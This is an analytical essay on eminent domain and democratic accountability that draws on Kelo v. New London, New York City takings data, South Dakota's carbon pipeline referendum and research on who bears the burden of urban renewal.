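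If the town draws the displaced household at random each time, every household expects 10 in benefits and has ten chances in a thousand of losing 100, an expected loss of 1. Its expected net gain is 9, so a sensible household would vote for the whole programme in advance. If the displaced household always comes from the same 20, each of them is displaced 0.5 times on average, for an expected loss of 50 and an expected net loss of 40. In general, if the losers come from a group of *n* households, each member's expected net gain is 10 − 1,000/*n*.

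| Displaced households come from | Expected result for each household in the group | Result for each other household |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 households | +9 | None outside the group |
| The same 100 households | 0 | +10 |
| The same 20 households | −40 | +10 |

The town's total gain is 9,000 in every row, so a planner who looked only at the total would see no difference. The difference might not show up in votes either. If the same 20 households always lose, the other 980 gain 10 each and can pass every project with 98 per cent of the vote. Elections therefore don't create reciprocity by themselves, because it depends on how the losses are distributed among households.

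Michelman described how political influence could spread such burdens. He considered a law that makes railway companies pay for the crossings that growing road traffic requires. It looks unfair, but it might be tolerable if railways and the businesses that ship by rail have enough friends in the legislature to have won something in return through vote trading. Michelman called it somewhat "heroic" to rely on such trading, though, given what Americans knew about factions and had recently learned from the civil rights struggle. The 20 households in the example also have few votes to trade.

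He also explained why losing every time feels worse than bad luck. People can live with random accidents and insure against them, but a majority acts on purpose. Someone who sees that a majority can choose her again has to spend time and money defending herself, and may stop investing in her property. He called the resulting harm "demoralization costs" and compared it with the cost of settling claims. On a purely utilitarian view, which aims at the greatest total benefit, the government should pay whenever demoralization costs would exceed settlement costs. If both would exceed the project's gains, it should drop the project.

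Michelman added a second test, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing whether they would end up worst off. Under this test, a refusal to pay is fair if the loser ought to be able to see how it fits a consistent practice that exposes people like her to less long-run risk than paying would.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose conservation officials ban travel across a wilderness, and a man has to close the hunting camp he can no longer reach. An administrator who cared only about the total might refuse to pay him and keep the decision quiet so that nobody else became discouraged. Under the fairness test, the man should be paid. That test comes close to one part of accountability because it requires a reason that the loser could accept, but it doesn't require that the loser be able to remove any official. The wise governor would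 pass the test if she chose the displaced households by lot and could give them such a reason. On the reciprocity view, accountability therefore matters mainly for its results.

The argument is weakest after the fact, from the displaced household's point of view. Before the draw, the household expected to gain 9. Afterwards, it has 10 in benefits and a loss of 100, which leaves it 90 worse off. It would take 100 projects, not ten, to make up for one displacement, and a household that has to leave the town may receive none of the later benefits. Mrs Dery was in her eighties when the city sued for her house, and she was unlikely to see even the benefits that arrived. The Kantian objection also applies, since good odds in a lottery don't give anyone the right to enter other people in it.

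### Guarding owners when politics fails

American lawyers make a more modest argument: judges can usually leave takings to elected bodies because voters can punish abuses, but should step in when voters can't or won't. John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) is the best-known general version. It argues that courts should not second-guess a legislature's values, but should intervene when the people in power have blocked the ways of replacing them, or when a majority systematically disadvantages a minority out of hostility or indifference.

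William Treanor applied this idea to property in *The Original Understanding of the Takings Clause and the Political Process* (1995). He argued that the clause originally required payment only when a government physically took property, because its supporters thought landowners were especially vulnerable to hostile majorities. He concluded that modern courts should order payment in the kinds of cases where the political process is now most likely to fail owners. According to Lunney's *A Critical Reexamination of the Takings Jurisprudence*, the Supreme Court's justices have agreed on a similar purpose for the clause, which is to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public should share.

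Atlantic Yards Report's *In NY, a "condemnor can condemn a Kasha Knish"* (2011), a post on a blog about a disputed Brooklyn development, mentions a commentator's suggestion that courts should defer to condemnations decided on by elected officials. By this argument, New York's judges were wrong to defer to an appointed agency in Utica, whatever the merits of the car park.

Levine-Schnur and Wagner want courts to encourage public debate and to make sure that politicians' forecasts have evidence behind them, through a review like the environmental assessments that many large projects already need. They oppose overturning *Kelo*, because a ban on economic development takings would restrict local democracy more than necessary. In New London, a court conducting such a review might have examined how many of the thousand promised jobs depended on Pfizer's staying, but it could not have considered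 whether Kelo ought to lose her house even if the plan would succeed.

The protection argument is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a failure of politics. In nearly every taking, a few owners lose to everybody else. If being outvoted counts as a failure, judges have to examine nearly every taking closely, which leaves almost no room for deference. If it doesn't, they need a way to tell a group that politics has failed from one that has merely lost. Prejudice is one sign of failure, but a city could want the Fort Trumbull owners' land without disliking them.

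People also disagree about which groups are politically weak. A few owners have only a few votes, which suggests that they need protection. But a few people who each stand to lose a home may organise much better than thousands who each stand to gain a slightly nicer waterfront. The nine owners in New London, for example, found lawyers and took their case to the Supreme Court. Michelman, by contrast, thought that when a burden falls on many people at once, each is probably losing little, since otherwise they would have joined forces to stop the project. Which account is closer to the truth depends on how elections and lobbying work in practice.

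There is also reason to doubt that courts can guard the political process well. Michelman examined the rules courts use to decide when a government must pay and found odd results. A landowner could collect if military jets flew low over his land, but there was respectable authority for paying him nothing if the same jets did the same harm from just outside his boundary. He would very likely be paid if a road widening took a foot of his unused frontage, but might not be if a change in traffic wrecked his business. Michelman concluded that courts could not do the job without much more help from legislatures and agencies. His examples concern payment, not the right to take, but a judge who looks for visible boundaries when deciding on payment may not be good at noticing who has been shut out of politics.

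On the protection argument, owners need no protection from the wise governor's takings, so accountability matters for its results. Her subjects would still have reason to want it, because without it they couldn't check that she was as fair as she seemed and would have no remedy if her successor was worse. But if another arrangement protected owners just as well, such as payment generous enough that they no longer minded the taking, the protection argument would give no reason to require accountability too.

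### Taking back what earlier governments gave away

The four arguments all concern what accountability does for eminent domain. Serkin (2011), in *Condemning the Decisions of the Past*, argued the reverse, that democratic accountability needs eminent domain. A democratic government has to respond to the people who live under it now, so one legislature can't pass a law that no later legislature may repeal. But it can still constrain later legislatures by selling public property, signing long contracts, granting building rights or letting a neighbourhood grow up around its plans.

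Contracts are the easier part of the problem, because an American court normally won't force a government to carry one out. The government can break the contract and pay what the other side spent in reliance on it. But it can't undo a building that is already standing in the same way, or building rights that have vested, meaning that the owner has gone far enough with a project for the law to protect those rights. For these cases, Serkin called eminent domain a "de-entrenching tool of last resort". It lets current voters buy back control over a decision that earlier voters made.

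His examples come from New York City. In 1976 the city adopted a zoning rule that steered sex shops and similar businesses into Times Square, to keep them out of other neighbourhoods. By the 1980s, a new administration wanted to disperse them. The Constitution protected the existing businesses against a simple change in zoning, so the redevelopment plan relied on condemning some of them. The city also came close to needing condemnation to reopen a Brooklyn jail. It had closed the jail, and as the area became fashionable, the city's comptroller suggested selling the building for flats. In 2010 the city decided to reopen the jail, which was easy only because it had never sold the building.

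Chicago leased out its parking meters for decades in return for a single payment. An alderman complained that the deal had filled one year's budget gap and cost the city about seventy years of revenue. Eminent domain could give the city back its say over parking, which affects how many people drive into the centre and where they shop. It couldn't recover the lost revenue, because the city would have to pay the leaseholder what the meters were worth.

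Serkin did not want governments to be able to reverse earlier commitments too easily, because people would be reluctant to build if a new council could simply undo the last one's promises. He thought that having to pay the market price and go through the eminent domain procedure made reversal about as difficult as it should be.

Serkin's argument is a good reason for elected governments to have the power of eminent domain, and it explains why abolishing that power would be a loss for democracy. It is weaker as a justification to the owner, because the city's regained freedom benefits voters at large, while step 2 of the accountability argument concerns the person who loses the property. Serkin acknowledged that some of those who stand in the way are "innocent" landowners who never meant to lock in any policy. His reasoning also does not extend easily to a pipeline company, which has no voters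 whose freedom of choice it could restore.

Takings can also limit what later governments can do. One of Serkin's own examples is Robert Moses, the official who built most of New York's expressways and bridges and, by some accounts, displaced 500,000 people. Moses used eminent domain to replace the city's older patterns of development with his own. Some of his roads cut neighbourhoods off from the water, and the city now needs eminent domain again to move those roads. A later government can at least reroute a road, at great expense. When New London's plan collapsed, the city still had the land, but no later council could restore the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood.

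## Do elections and public opinion restrain governments that take land?

If accountability matters for its results, as the reciprocity and protection arguments imply, it has to change what governments do. New York City is a good test because, after *Kelo*, neither the courts nor the state legislature gave the city much legal reason to limit its use of eminent domain.

### New York City after *Kelo*

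Levine-Schnur and Wagner cite surveys in which 80 to 90 per cent of people disagreed with *Kelo*, and all but five states changed their laws in response to the ruling. In New York, one of the five, legislators proposed at least seventeen bills and passed none. New York City had told the Supreme Court that it regarded eminent domain as a crucial tool, and lawyers at the Institute for Justice later accused it of a binge of takings for private developers.

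Levine-Schnur (2023), in *Is the government exhausting its powers?*, checked that accusation against every known taking in the city between 1991 and 2019. She separated takings for traditional public uses, such as roads and schools, from those for private housing, commercial ventures and similar renewal schemes. The 90 per cent fall after *Kelo*, mentioned earlier, was in the renewal takings. The city still took land for six or seven projects a year on average, about as many as before, but now mostly for things the public would use.

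The numbers behind that percentage are small. If one project in three was for economic development before *Kelo*, or about two a year, a 90 per cent fall would leave roughly three in the whole period from 2006 to 2019, and a few more or fewer would change the percentage considerably. The yearly totals also count projects, so a scheme that clears several blocks counts the same as one that takes a single shop. The data presumably omit owners who sold because they expected to lose in court, as many in New London may have done.

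The cause of the fall in takings is harder to establish. Levine-Schnur and Wagner credit public anger, but they concede that the city may have run out of suitable projects or that the spread of protected historic districts may have ruled out new ones. In either case, takings would have dwindled even without the Supreme Court's ruling in Kelo. The financial crisis that began two years after the ruling could also have discouraged private building.

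A before-and-after comparison within one city can't separate these causes, because they would all produce fewer renewal takings after 2005. A similar city whose residents never heard about *Kelo* would help, but the whole country heard about it at once. Timing doesn't settle the matter either. Levine-Schnur and Wagner point out that the fall in takings lasted long after the public lost interest in the case, which might mean that officials had learned a lasting lesson. But if officials were afraid of angry voters, we would expect some of the old projects to come back as the anger faded, while a city that had run out of projects would see no such recovery. Levine-Schnur's own article claims only "qualified support" for the idea that officials were following public opinion, which seems about right. The later article states the point more strongly in its abstract and conclusion than its discussion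 of the rival explanations justifies.

The study offers stronger evidence against the claim that *Kelo* led to a surge of takings in New York City. Whatever the reason, the city used much less of the power than the law allowed. This may not be true of the country as a whole. An Institute for Justice count found 5,783 properties seized or condemned in roughly the first year after *Kelo*, two and a half times the number between 1998 and 2002. The institute campaigns against such takings, and its count covers a much shorter period than Levine-Schnur's, so both findings could be true.

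### Better at politics than at economics

In the same article, Levine-Schnur and Wagner describe a companion study of jobs and businesses. It used business records from 1997 to 2024 that gave each firm's exact location and included self-employed people. They compared changes in the number of jobs and businesses on the plots the city had redeveloped with changes on plots 200 to 400 metres away. In case the benefits had spilled over to the neighbours, they then added plots within 200 metres to the redeveloped group, and they tried other distances up to 800 metres. Jobs and businesses on the redeveloped plots fell slightly relative to the others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

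This method is good at finding local benefits, the kind New London's planners had promised. It would miss a benefit spread evenly over the city, such as extra tax revenue, although an earlier study comparing whole states found no sign that these takings raised tax revenue. Some of the New York projects were also for private housing, which may succeed without employing anybody. But the study does undermine promises of jobs as a justification for takings.

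Levine-Schnur and Wagner conclude that local governments understand politics better than economics. Officials seem to notice when a taking will make people angry, but they are poor at predicting what the land will produce. If this is right, it weakens the view that voters alone can hold governments accountable for takings. Voters can see a family lose its house on the evening news, but they are less likely to notice fifteen years later that the promised jobs never arrived, and by then the mayor who promised them has usually left office.

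This is why they want courts to require a review of the forecasts, like the environmental review of large projects. An independent economist would examine the promised benefits, and the government would have to prove with data that they were realistic. The plan would need commitments specific enough to measure later. Residents could dispute the figures before the city took any property. Judges would check that someone competent had examined the forecasts, but would not themselves predict whether a hotel would succeed.

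Environmental review is slow and expensive, and Levine-Schnur and Wagner acknowledge that California exempted most new housing in its cities from it in 2025 for reasons like these. They respond that the review should be proportional to the size of the project. A more serious worry is that the reviewers might not be independent. Consultants and state agencies examined New London's plan, and none stopped it. A city that chooses and pays its own economist could probably pass the new test as easily as the old one.

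They would hold the Utica car park to a lower standard, since it provides an actual service rather than a vague promise of growth. They add that if local people saw that taking as an abuse, politicians would respond by changing their future decisions. That may be true, but Bowers would still have lost the lot. Even on the most favourable reading of the New York evidence, the people who benefited from the anger over *Kelo* were owners whose land the city might have taken later. Susette Kelo had already lost her property, and Step 2 of the accountability argument requires the taker to answer to the person who loses it.

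### The carbon pipeline in South Dakota

Landowners in South Dakota did better because they reached the voters before anyone took their land. Summit Carbon Solutions, an Iowa company, wanted to build a $5.5 billion pipeline through five states to carry carbon dioxide from 57 ethanol plants to North Dakota for burial underground. Federal tax credits would help pay for it. South Dakota News Watch (2024) reported that by 2023 the company had voluntary agreements for about 80 per cent of the land it needed in the state. For the rest, it might have to use eminent domain, as other pipeline companies do.

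The state's three elected Public Utilities Commissioners unanimously rejected the project in September 2023. Several counties required pipelines to be a minimum distance from homes and other buildings, and the route could not comply with all of these rules. A record 418 people and organisations had formally joined the case.

In early 2024 the legislature passed Senate Bill 201, which its sponsors presented as part of a "Landowner Bill of Rights". According to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota Referred Law 21, Regulation of Carbon Dioxide Pipelines Referendum (2024)*, the Senate passed the bill 23 to 11, the House passed it 40 to 30, and Governor Kristi Noem signed it on 7 March. It made companies bury pipelines to a minimum depth and pay for leaks and damage, and it let counties charge them a dollar a foot, with at least half of the money going to tax relief for affected owners. It also required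 counties to show that their limits on the route were reasonable, whereas previously the company had to show that they were unreasonable. Opponents saw this as a way of clearing the route for Summit.

The bill did not address eminent domain, an omission that was many owners' main grievance. Will Mortenson, the House majority leader and one of the bill's sponsors, called the subject "the biggest red herring" in the dispute. In 2023 he had supported a bill to restrict eminent domain for carbon pipelines, but it failed in the Senate. He put together the 2024 package because he expected the same resistance.

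In the Republican primary on 4 June, 11 of the 38 legislators defending their seats lost, according to South Dakota News Watch, which attributed many of the defeats to the property dispute. The Dakota Scout's *Primary voters punish pipeline supporters in wave of defeats* counts 14 defeats and adds that leaders of both chambers were among the losers. The higher figure probably includes legislators who lost while running for a different seat, such as a House member running for the Senate.

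Meanwhile, volunteers were collecting signatures to put the law itself to a vote. They needed 17,509 and submitted an estimated 31,432 valid ones without using paid collectors. On 5 November voters rejected the law by 242,459 to 165,682, or 59 per cent to 41. In March 2025 the next legislature banned the use of eminent domain for carbon dioxide pipelines, and Noem's successor, Larry Rhoden, signed the ban.

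Summit has not recovered. In October 2026 it still had no permit to cross South Dakota (Beach, *North Dakota Judge Rules In Favor Of Local Control*), and it has drawn up an alternative plan to store the gas in Wyoming. It had already given up two of its three storage permits in North Dakota (KFGO, *Summit forfeits two CO2 storage permits in North Dakota*, 2026). In Iowa it was asking regulators to speed up its next round of hearings (Beamer, *What’s Next for Summit’s Carbon ‘Pipeline to Nowhere’?*, 2026). Owners in North Dakota have relied more on judges. A group of them and two counties brought a case in which a judge ruled that the state's rules on pipeline routes do not automatically override county rules, according to Beach. The judge left Summit's permit in place but told the state commission to look again at public safety and the county rules.

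Congress may be able to undo a victory won in one state. In *URGENT* (2026), an online appeal, South Dakota campaigners asked people to telephone their senators before a vote on 16 November because they believed a federal bill would let carbon pipelines bypass the state's commission. If they are right about the bill, the people who won in 2024 would have to win again in Congress, where South Dakota has two of the hundred senators.

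### Why these owners won

The South Dakota owners had several advantages over the nine in New London. They were numerous and spread over a long route, so many legislators had affected owners in their districts. The dispute over county rules also gave people who would never have a pipeline on their own land a reason to care. The company was from another state, and its goal of cutting carbon emissions had little appeal for many conservative voters. Jim Eschenbaum, who led the campaign, called the alarm over climate change foolishness. But he also said he would step aside if Summit got every agreement voluntarily, and would "dig in my heels for that very last landowner" if it did not.

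The owners also had time to campaign, because the commission's refusal in 2023 had kept digging from starting. In Utica, by contrast, the owner's last chance to speak was at a hearing that most people in the county probably never heard about.

South Dakota voters rejected the carbon pipeline law although the campaign for it spent slightly more than the campaign against it, about $246,000 to $219,000, according to committee reports collected by Ballotpedia. Ed Fischbach, an affected landowner, said after the vote that Summit and its partners had outspent the opponents more than tenfold, according to Tupper, Hult and Huber (2024), in *Carbon pipeline law tossed out by South Dakota voters*. He may have been counting lobbying or other company spending.

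The result should not be treated as the considered judgement of informed voters, though. A poll about two weeks before the election found 36 per cent in favour, 40 per cent against and nearly 24 per cent undecided. If nobody else changed their mind, about four in five of the undecided voted no. Tupper and colleagues spoke to two women in Sioux Falls who found the question baffling and both voted no, though one thought she should have left it blank. People who don't understand a proposal often prefer to leave things as they are, which helped the owners in this referendum. The same habit would hurt owners in a referendum on whether to give them a new protection.

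Voters struck down a law that did not mention eminent domain, yet the legislators who took office afterwards seem to have understood what voters wanted, and they restricted eminent domain. Elections give officials only a rough idea of voters' wishes, but when candidates discussed pipelines in the preceding primary, they talked about little except eminent domain, so the new members had a clear indication.

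### Can voters police the power?

In the first year after *Kelo*, Sperow, a lecturer and former litigator for the federal government, argued in *The Kelo Legacy* (2006) that voters should discipline officials at the polls and that most of the new state laws were a mistake. She thought that no legislature could foresee every good reason for taking land, and that bans on economic development takings would leave cities unable to rebuild run-down areas. She considered laws that allowed takings only in "blighted" places elitist because they exposed the poor to a power that the rich would escape. She also repeated a warning from two other law professors that governments without eminent domain may turn to regulation and taxes, for which owners get no compensation.

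Sperow favored one kind of new law, which would require more notice and more hearings. She argued that citizens who turn up and are ignored will know whom to vote against. She quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that property owners are "not some helpless, marginalized minority" and have plenty of political power. As evidence that participation works, she mentioned that Susette Kelo kept her house because the government agreed to move it to another site. This is weak evidence, since Kelo had fought to stay where she was.

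The South Dakota case supports Sperow's confidence in voters but not her preference for elections over legislation. The owners followed her recommendations by attending hearings and voting out legislators who had ignored them. But they wanted the new legislators to pass a statute. Sperow does not mention that a statute has the advantage of still applying after voters stop paying attention.

*Déjà Vu All Over Again* (Fleck and Hanssen, 2006) asks why Americans have spent two centuries granting governments the power of eminent domain, getting angry about how they used it, restricting it, and then granting it again. The paper uses a model to show that sensible people could repeat this cycle without being forgetful.

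In the model, the public decides each year whether to grant a power whose value that year is *v* + λ*e*₁ + (1 − λ)*e*₂. Here *v* is the power's long-run average value, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are last year's and this year's surprises, each equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much last year's events reveal about this year. The public has seen *e*₁ but not *e*₂, so its best forecast of the value is *F* = *v* + λ*e*₁, and it grants the power only if *F* is above zero. After a bad year it may withdraw a power that is worth having on average, and after a good year it may grant the power again.

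A court that blocked every harmful use would save the public (1 − λ − *F*)² ÷ 4(1 − λ) on average. If the court blocks harmful uses only some of the time, the expected saving falls in proportion. The table gives the expected saving for a power with an average value of 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

| Last year's surprise | Expected value with no court | With a court that acts half the time | With a court that always acts |
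|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| −0.8 | −0.30 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

In the model, if a court always intervenes, the public grants officials the power to take land in all three cases. If the court intervenes only half the time, the public grants it only after the good year. Reliable judges therefore make people more willing to trust officials with the power, which is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that judges get in the way of democracy. The fury over *Kelo* puzzled lawyers because the decision followed precedents going back to 1954. Under the model, one explanation is that the public learned in 2005 that the Supreme Court would not intervene, and sensibly became less willing to leave the power with officials.

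Fleck and Hanssen found the same cycle in five periods of American history. Colonial legislatures let the owners of grist mills flood their neighbours' land, but required the mills to grind anyone's grain at a regulated price. In the early nineteenth century, cotton mills with no such duties claimed the same right, and landowners objected. The economists argue that each time, either the courts restrained the power or angry voters forced a change in the law, but the remedy covered only the current abuse and the problem returned somewhere else. South Dakota fits this pattern well. Sperow lists it among the states that prohibited takings for economic development after *Kelo*, yet its landowners were fighting a pipeline company less than twenty years later. New York is a poor fit because its courts did not restrain the power and its legislature did not change the law.

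Fleck and Hanssen's model assumes that the public learns each year how much good or harm the power to take land did. It is hard to see how an ordinary voter could know this, since Levine-Schnur and Wagner needed decades of records on individual plots to look for an effect on jobs. The model also assumes that everyone shares the gains and losses, though Fleck and Hanssen relax this assumption. When one group controls the decision and others bear the losses, that group may keep granting a power that does more harm than good.

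Ilya Somin, a law professor, challenged the first assumption in *The Limits of Backlash* (2009), arguing that political ignorance explains three odd facts about the reaction to *Kelo*. First, people were outraged by a ruling that changed little, because they had not known that such takings were already legal. Second, legislators passed many laws that did almost nothing and could expect credit for them. These laws usually let the same takings continue as the removal of "blight". Third, the laws that voters adopted by referendum tended to be much stronger than those that legislatures wrote. In a survey for the article, only 13 per cent of Americans knew whether their own state had passed an effective reform.

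Bert Gall of the Institute for Justice, which represented Kelo, thought this far too gloomy. He replied in *Bert Gall of the Institute for Justice Presents an Optimistic Take* that the backlash had won substantial reforms very quickly and that Somin had fitted the facts to his theory. Their disagreement weakens the survey result a little, because if two specialists who both opposed *Kelo* could not agree on which reforms were effective, the question was a hard one to put to the public. But it doesn't show that voters monitor the power closely, since a legislature can pass a law whose effect even specialists dispute without much fear of being found out.

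Somin's third fact suggests that the form of the vote matters as well as how much voters know. In an ordinary election, voters weigh a candidate's record on eminent domain along with schools, taxes and party loyalty. In a referendum they consider the issue more or less alone, and a few hundred determined owners can explain it to their neighbours. South Dakota's constitution lets citizens force a vote on a law that the legislature has just passed. New York's does not, which may partly explain why seventeen bills could fail there without anyone losing their seat.

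## Does membership protect owners who are poor or outnumbered?

The landowners who beat the carbon pipeline lived in many legislative districts, had time to organise and could count on neighbours who also owned land. Judge Posner's remark that property owners are not a helpless minority describes them well, but it is less true of a family in a run-down city district, even though the adults in that family can vote in the same elections. If cities mostly clear districts like that one, membership in a political community gives the least protection to the people who most need it.

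### What the *Kelo* dissenters predicted

Writing for all four dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelo v. New London* (2005), Justice O'Connor argued that the Fifth Amendment's limits on takings exist particularly to protect owners who cannot defend themselves politically against a majority.

O'Connor argued that the majority had made the public use requirement meaningless. Almost any lawful business creates a few jobs or pays some tax, so a city that can justify a taking by such side effects can take any property. In her example, a state may replace a Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton, but it would have no reason to do the reverse. She therefore expected property to pass from people with fewer resources to people with more, and the gains to go to "citizens with disproportionate influence and power in the political process", such as large companies and developers.

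New London's record on this point is mixed. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of Eminent Domain Abuse* summarises Somin's hearing testimony that Pfizer had lobbied for the project and that the NLDC's chair was married to a Pfizer executive. He didn't think she had acted to enrich the company, but he thought such connections shape what officials see as the public interest. The plan would also have demolished three plaintiffs' homes on a parcel where it spared the Italian Dramatic Club, a private cultural organisation.

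Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the majority, put more weight on the trial judge's findings. After examining the officials' correspondence with the companies and hearing testimony from both, the judge concluded that the city wanted to take advantage of Pfizer's arrival rather than to favour Pfizer. The city had also picked its developer from a group of applicants. O'Connor thought that a search for bad motives missed the problem, because this kind of taking produces the private gain and the public gain together. On her view, a company could have too much influence even over an honest council.

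Justice Clarence Thomas joined her dissent and wrote his own, in which he expected the losses to fall on poor communities because they are less likely to put their land to its most profitable use and are "the least politically powerful". He cited a footnote from a 1938 case in which the Court had suggested that judges should look harder at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", groups that are set apart from other voters and that ordinary politics may fail to protect. Ely's theory of judicial review grew out of the same footnote. Thomas wrote that if the footnote justified close review anywhere, it did so for powerless owners, yet the Court was deferring to the governments that took their land.

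His two reasons need separate evidence. Cities that want cheap, underused land might choose poor districts even if the residents had plenty of influence.

### Whom urban renewal displaced

Thomas's main evidence was urban renewal, a federal programme that from 1949 helped cities clear districts they considered slums and pass the land to developers. Carpenter and Ross's *Victimizing the Vulnerable* (2007), a report for the Institute for Justice, puts the number displaced by 1963 at about 177,000 families and another 66,000 single people. Of the roughly 118,000 families whose race is known, 78 per cent were nonwhite. Thomas, using a different source, gave 63 per cent for the same years.

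The gap between these figures is large but makes little difference here. Even if the lower figure is right and every family of unknown race was white, nonwhite families would still make up about 42 per cent of the total, at a time when roughly one American in nine was nonwhite (the share was higher in the big cities). For the whole programme, up to 1973, Hilary Shelton of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights an estimate by the psychiatrist Mindy Fullilove that 2,532 projects in 992 cities displaced a million people, two-thirds of them African American. Few could move back. By 1963 the programme had produced only 48,000 new homes, 20,000 of them cheap.

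Many of the governments behind these numbers were not accountable to the people they moved, so the numbers don't prove that accountable governments prey on the weak. In the part of Washington that the Supreme Court let planners clear in *Berman*, more than 97 per cent of the people who lost their homes were Black. J. Peter Byrne, a professor of property law, reminded the Commission that the city then had no elected government, and that federal appointees ran the redevelopment agency. In much of the South, officials kept most Black citizens from voting until 1965. Elsewhere, Byrne said, mayors spent federal money through special agencies that bypassed ordinary local politics. Under the accountability argument, takings like these are illegitimate, so they count in its favour.

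Chicago is a harder case for the argument because its Black residents could vote. In the 1940s, protesters said that the Lake Meadows project on the South Side was clearing Black people rather than slums, and they asked the city to start where the slums were. According to Gail Heriot, a member of the Commission, the protesters delayed the project but did not save the area.

Byrne, in *Condemnation of Low Income Residential Communities Under the Takings Clause*, credits legislators with ending urban renewal on this scale. They ended the federal subsidies, gave residents more protection and made planners consider historic buildings and the environment first. Political accountability eventually worked, but too late to help the million people who had already moved.

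### The areas that cities chose later

Carpenter and Ross studied whether the pattern had continued after urban renewal. They used an Institute for Justice database of places where governments had used eminent domain for private development since 2003, or had marked land for it. Of these projects, 348 included homes, and the researchers kept the 184, in 112 cities, for which they could find a map. They matched each project to a census block group, a small cluster of city blocks, and compared its residents in the 2000 census with those of the surrounding community. They also gave figures for Fort Trumbull, the neighbourhood in *Kelo*.

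| Share of residents (for renting, of households) | 184 targeted areas | Surrounding communities | Fort Trumbull | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic or racial minority | 58% | 45% | 42% | 22% |
| In poverty | 25% | 16% | 18% | 7% |
| No high school diploma | 34% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| Renting | 58% | 45% | 66% | 33% |

The differences between the targeted areas and their surroundings are too large to be due to chance. Incomes were also lower in the targeted areas, by about $4,000 a year, while the shares of children and old people were nearly the same. Carpenter and Ross's journal article *Testing O'Connor and Thomas* (2009) reported the same pattern. City Journal's *Robin Hood in Reverse* reports a wider gap in renting in New York City, where 87 per cent of residents in project areas rented, compared with 62 per cent in the surrounding areas.

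These are averages, and 19 of the 184 areas were white and middle-class. In the village of Lake Zurich, Illinois, only 0.3 per cent of the project area's residents were poor. Residents held a candlelight vigil against a plan for shops and flats, but the village still acquired 34 properties, the last in April 2006 from owners who dropped a lawsuit. Fort Trumbull was also atypical. It was poorer than Connecticut as a whole, but apart from its many renters it looked much like the average surrounding community in the table.

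The study does not control for the condition of the property, which limits what it can show about causes. Suppose two districts have the same ageing buildings and cheap land, but one is home to retired teachers who attend every council meeting and the other to recent immigrants who work evenings. If cities usually cleared the immigrants' district, political weakness would explain at least part of the choice. If they cleared both equally often, the buildings would explain the choice. Carpenter and Ross could not tell these explanations apart because they compared targeted areas with whole communities, including their good streets. Reason's *Kick 'Em While They're Down* calls the differences "pretty much inevitable" when the test for a taking is whether the land has a more valuable use.

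Byrne also objected that the figures describe everyone in an area, so they don't show which properties a city took or who owned them, and that they leave out how far residents took part in the decision and who gained from the project. The researchers also worked for the organisation that had represented Kelo, though they cautioned that their data did not imply deliberate discrimination.

The comparison therefore supports Thomas's claim that the losses fall more heavily on poor and minority communities, but not his claim that this happens because those communities lack power. The reason may matter little to a resident who has to move. In South Dakota, influential landowners stopped a company that needed their particular land, so a district that cities choose for its cheap land probably lacks such influence.

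### A divided Commission

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a bipartisan federal agency that studies discrimination and advises the government, held its hearing in August 2011. It made no recommendations as a body, but five commissioners published their own statements.

Byrne and Somin gave the Commission opposite accounts of how well politics protects poor and minority owners. Byrne argued that Black voters had gained power in nearly every large city, that projects now depended on local money and consent, and that officials avoided taking homes because of the publicity. His example was the Skyland shopping centre in Washington, where an elected mayor and a mostly Black council approved taking some shops to make room for a supermarket. A lawyer for the displaced businesses wrote to the Commission that there was already a Safeway across the street. Somin welcomed the change in voting power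 but pointed out that the urban poor still had very little of it, and that politicians who want to stay in office look after people who can help them do so.

The chairman, Martin Castro, saw isolated abuses but no widespread pattern. He thought highways had done far more harm to minority property, and he accused his conservative colleagues of caring about unequal effects only when property rights were at stake. Abigail Thernstrom, who had sat on the Institute for Justice's board for ten years, believed profit had replaced racial hostility as the motive, and she wanted a narrower definition of public use. Heriot maintained that the best available evidence still showed a disproportionate burden on minorities. Roberta Achtenberg, who supported Castro's statement, complained that there was almost no recent data, and Byrne agreed.

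Dave Kladney found no proof of racial discrimination either. He wrote that the hearing showed that "the wealthy are able to take advantage of the less well-off", and gave this as a reason the subject fell outside the Commission's work. His observation is also very close to what O'Connor had predicted. The accountability argument doesn't depend on whether people lack influence because of their race or their poverty, so the commissioners' sharpest disagreement matters less to it than it did to them.

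### A vote that never wins

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that someone who loses a vote should accept the result. People disagree about how to arrange the world they share, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience. Giving each person an equal say treats them as equals in a way they can all see. Someone who loses and then refuses to comply puts her own judgement above everybody else's. If he is right, Susette Kelo had some duty to accept a vote of New London's council, even a foolish one, although she could go on arguing and suing.

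Christiano recognises that this reasoning is harder to apply to a persistent minority, a group that has a vote but regularly loses on the matters that affect it most. Suppose that on every question about development, the same 60 per cent of a city's voters outvote the same 40 per cent. If people divided differently on each question, almost everyone would win about half the time, but here the smaller group never wins. The larger group need not be hostile, and it may sincerely believe that new flats and a wider road are good for the whole city. But members of the smaller group live in a place shaped throughout by other people's judgement. Their equal vote no longer gives them an equal say, so their duty to accept the results is weaker, especially on the questions they always lose. They still have ordinary reasons to obey other laws, such as traffic rules.

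The nine owners in *Kelo* probably weren't a persistent minority, since they lost one dispute and might have been on the winning side in others. The residents of downtown El Paso, Texas, are a better candidate. A 2006 redevelopment plan there covered more than 100 acres. Nearly all of the residents belonged to a minority group, 56 per cent were poor and 80 per cent had no high school diploma. Most of El Paso is Hispanic, so poverty probably set these residents apart from the city's majority more than ethnicity did. A councilman who supported the plan said there had been 53 plans in 50 years. Most had evidently come to nothing, so the residents hadn't always lost, but they had to keep defending the same streets. After protests, the council promised in December 2006 not to condemn anything until November 2008, which left the owners of more than 300 properties unsure whether to make repairs.

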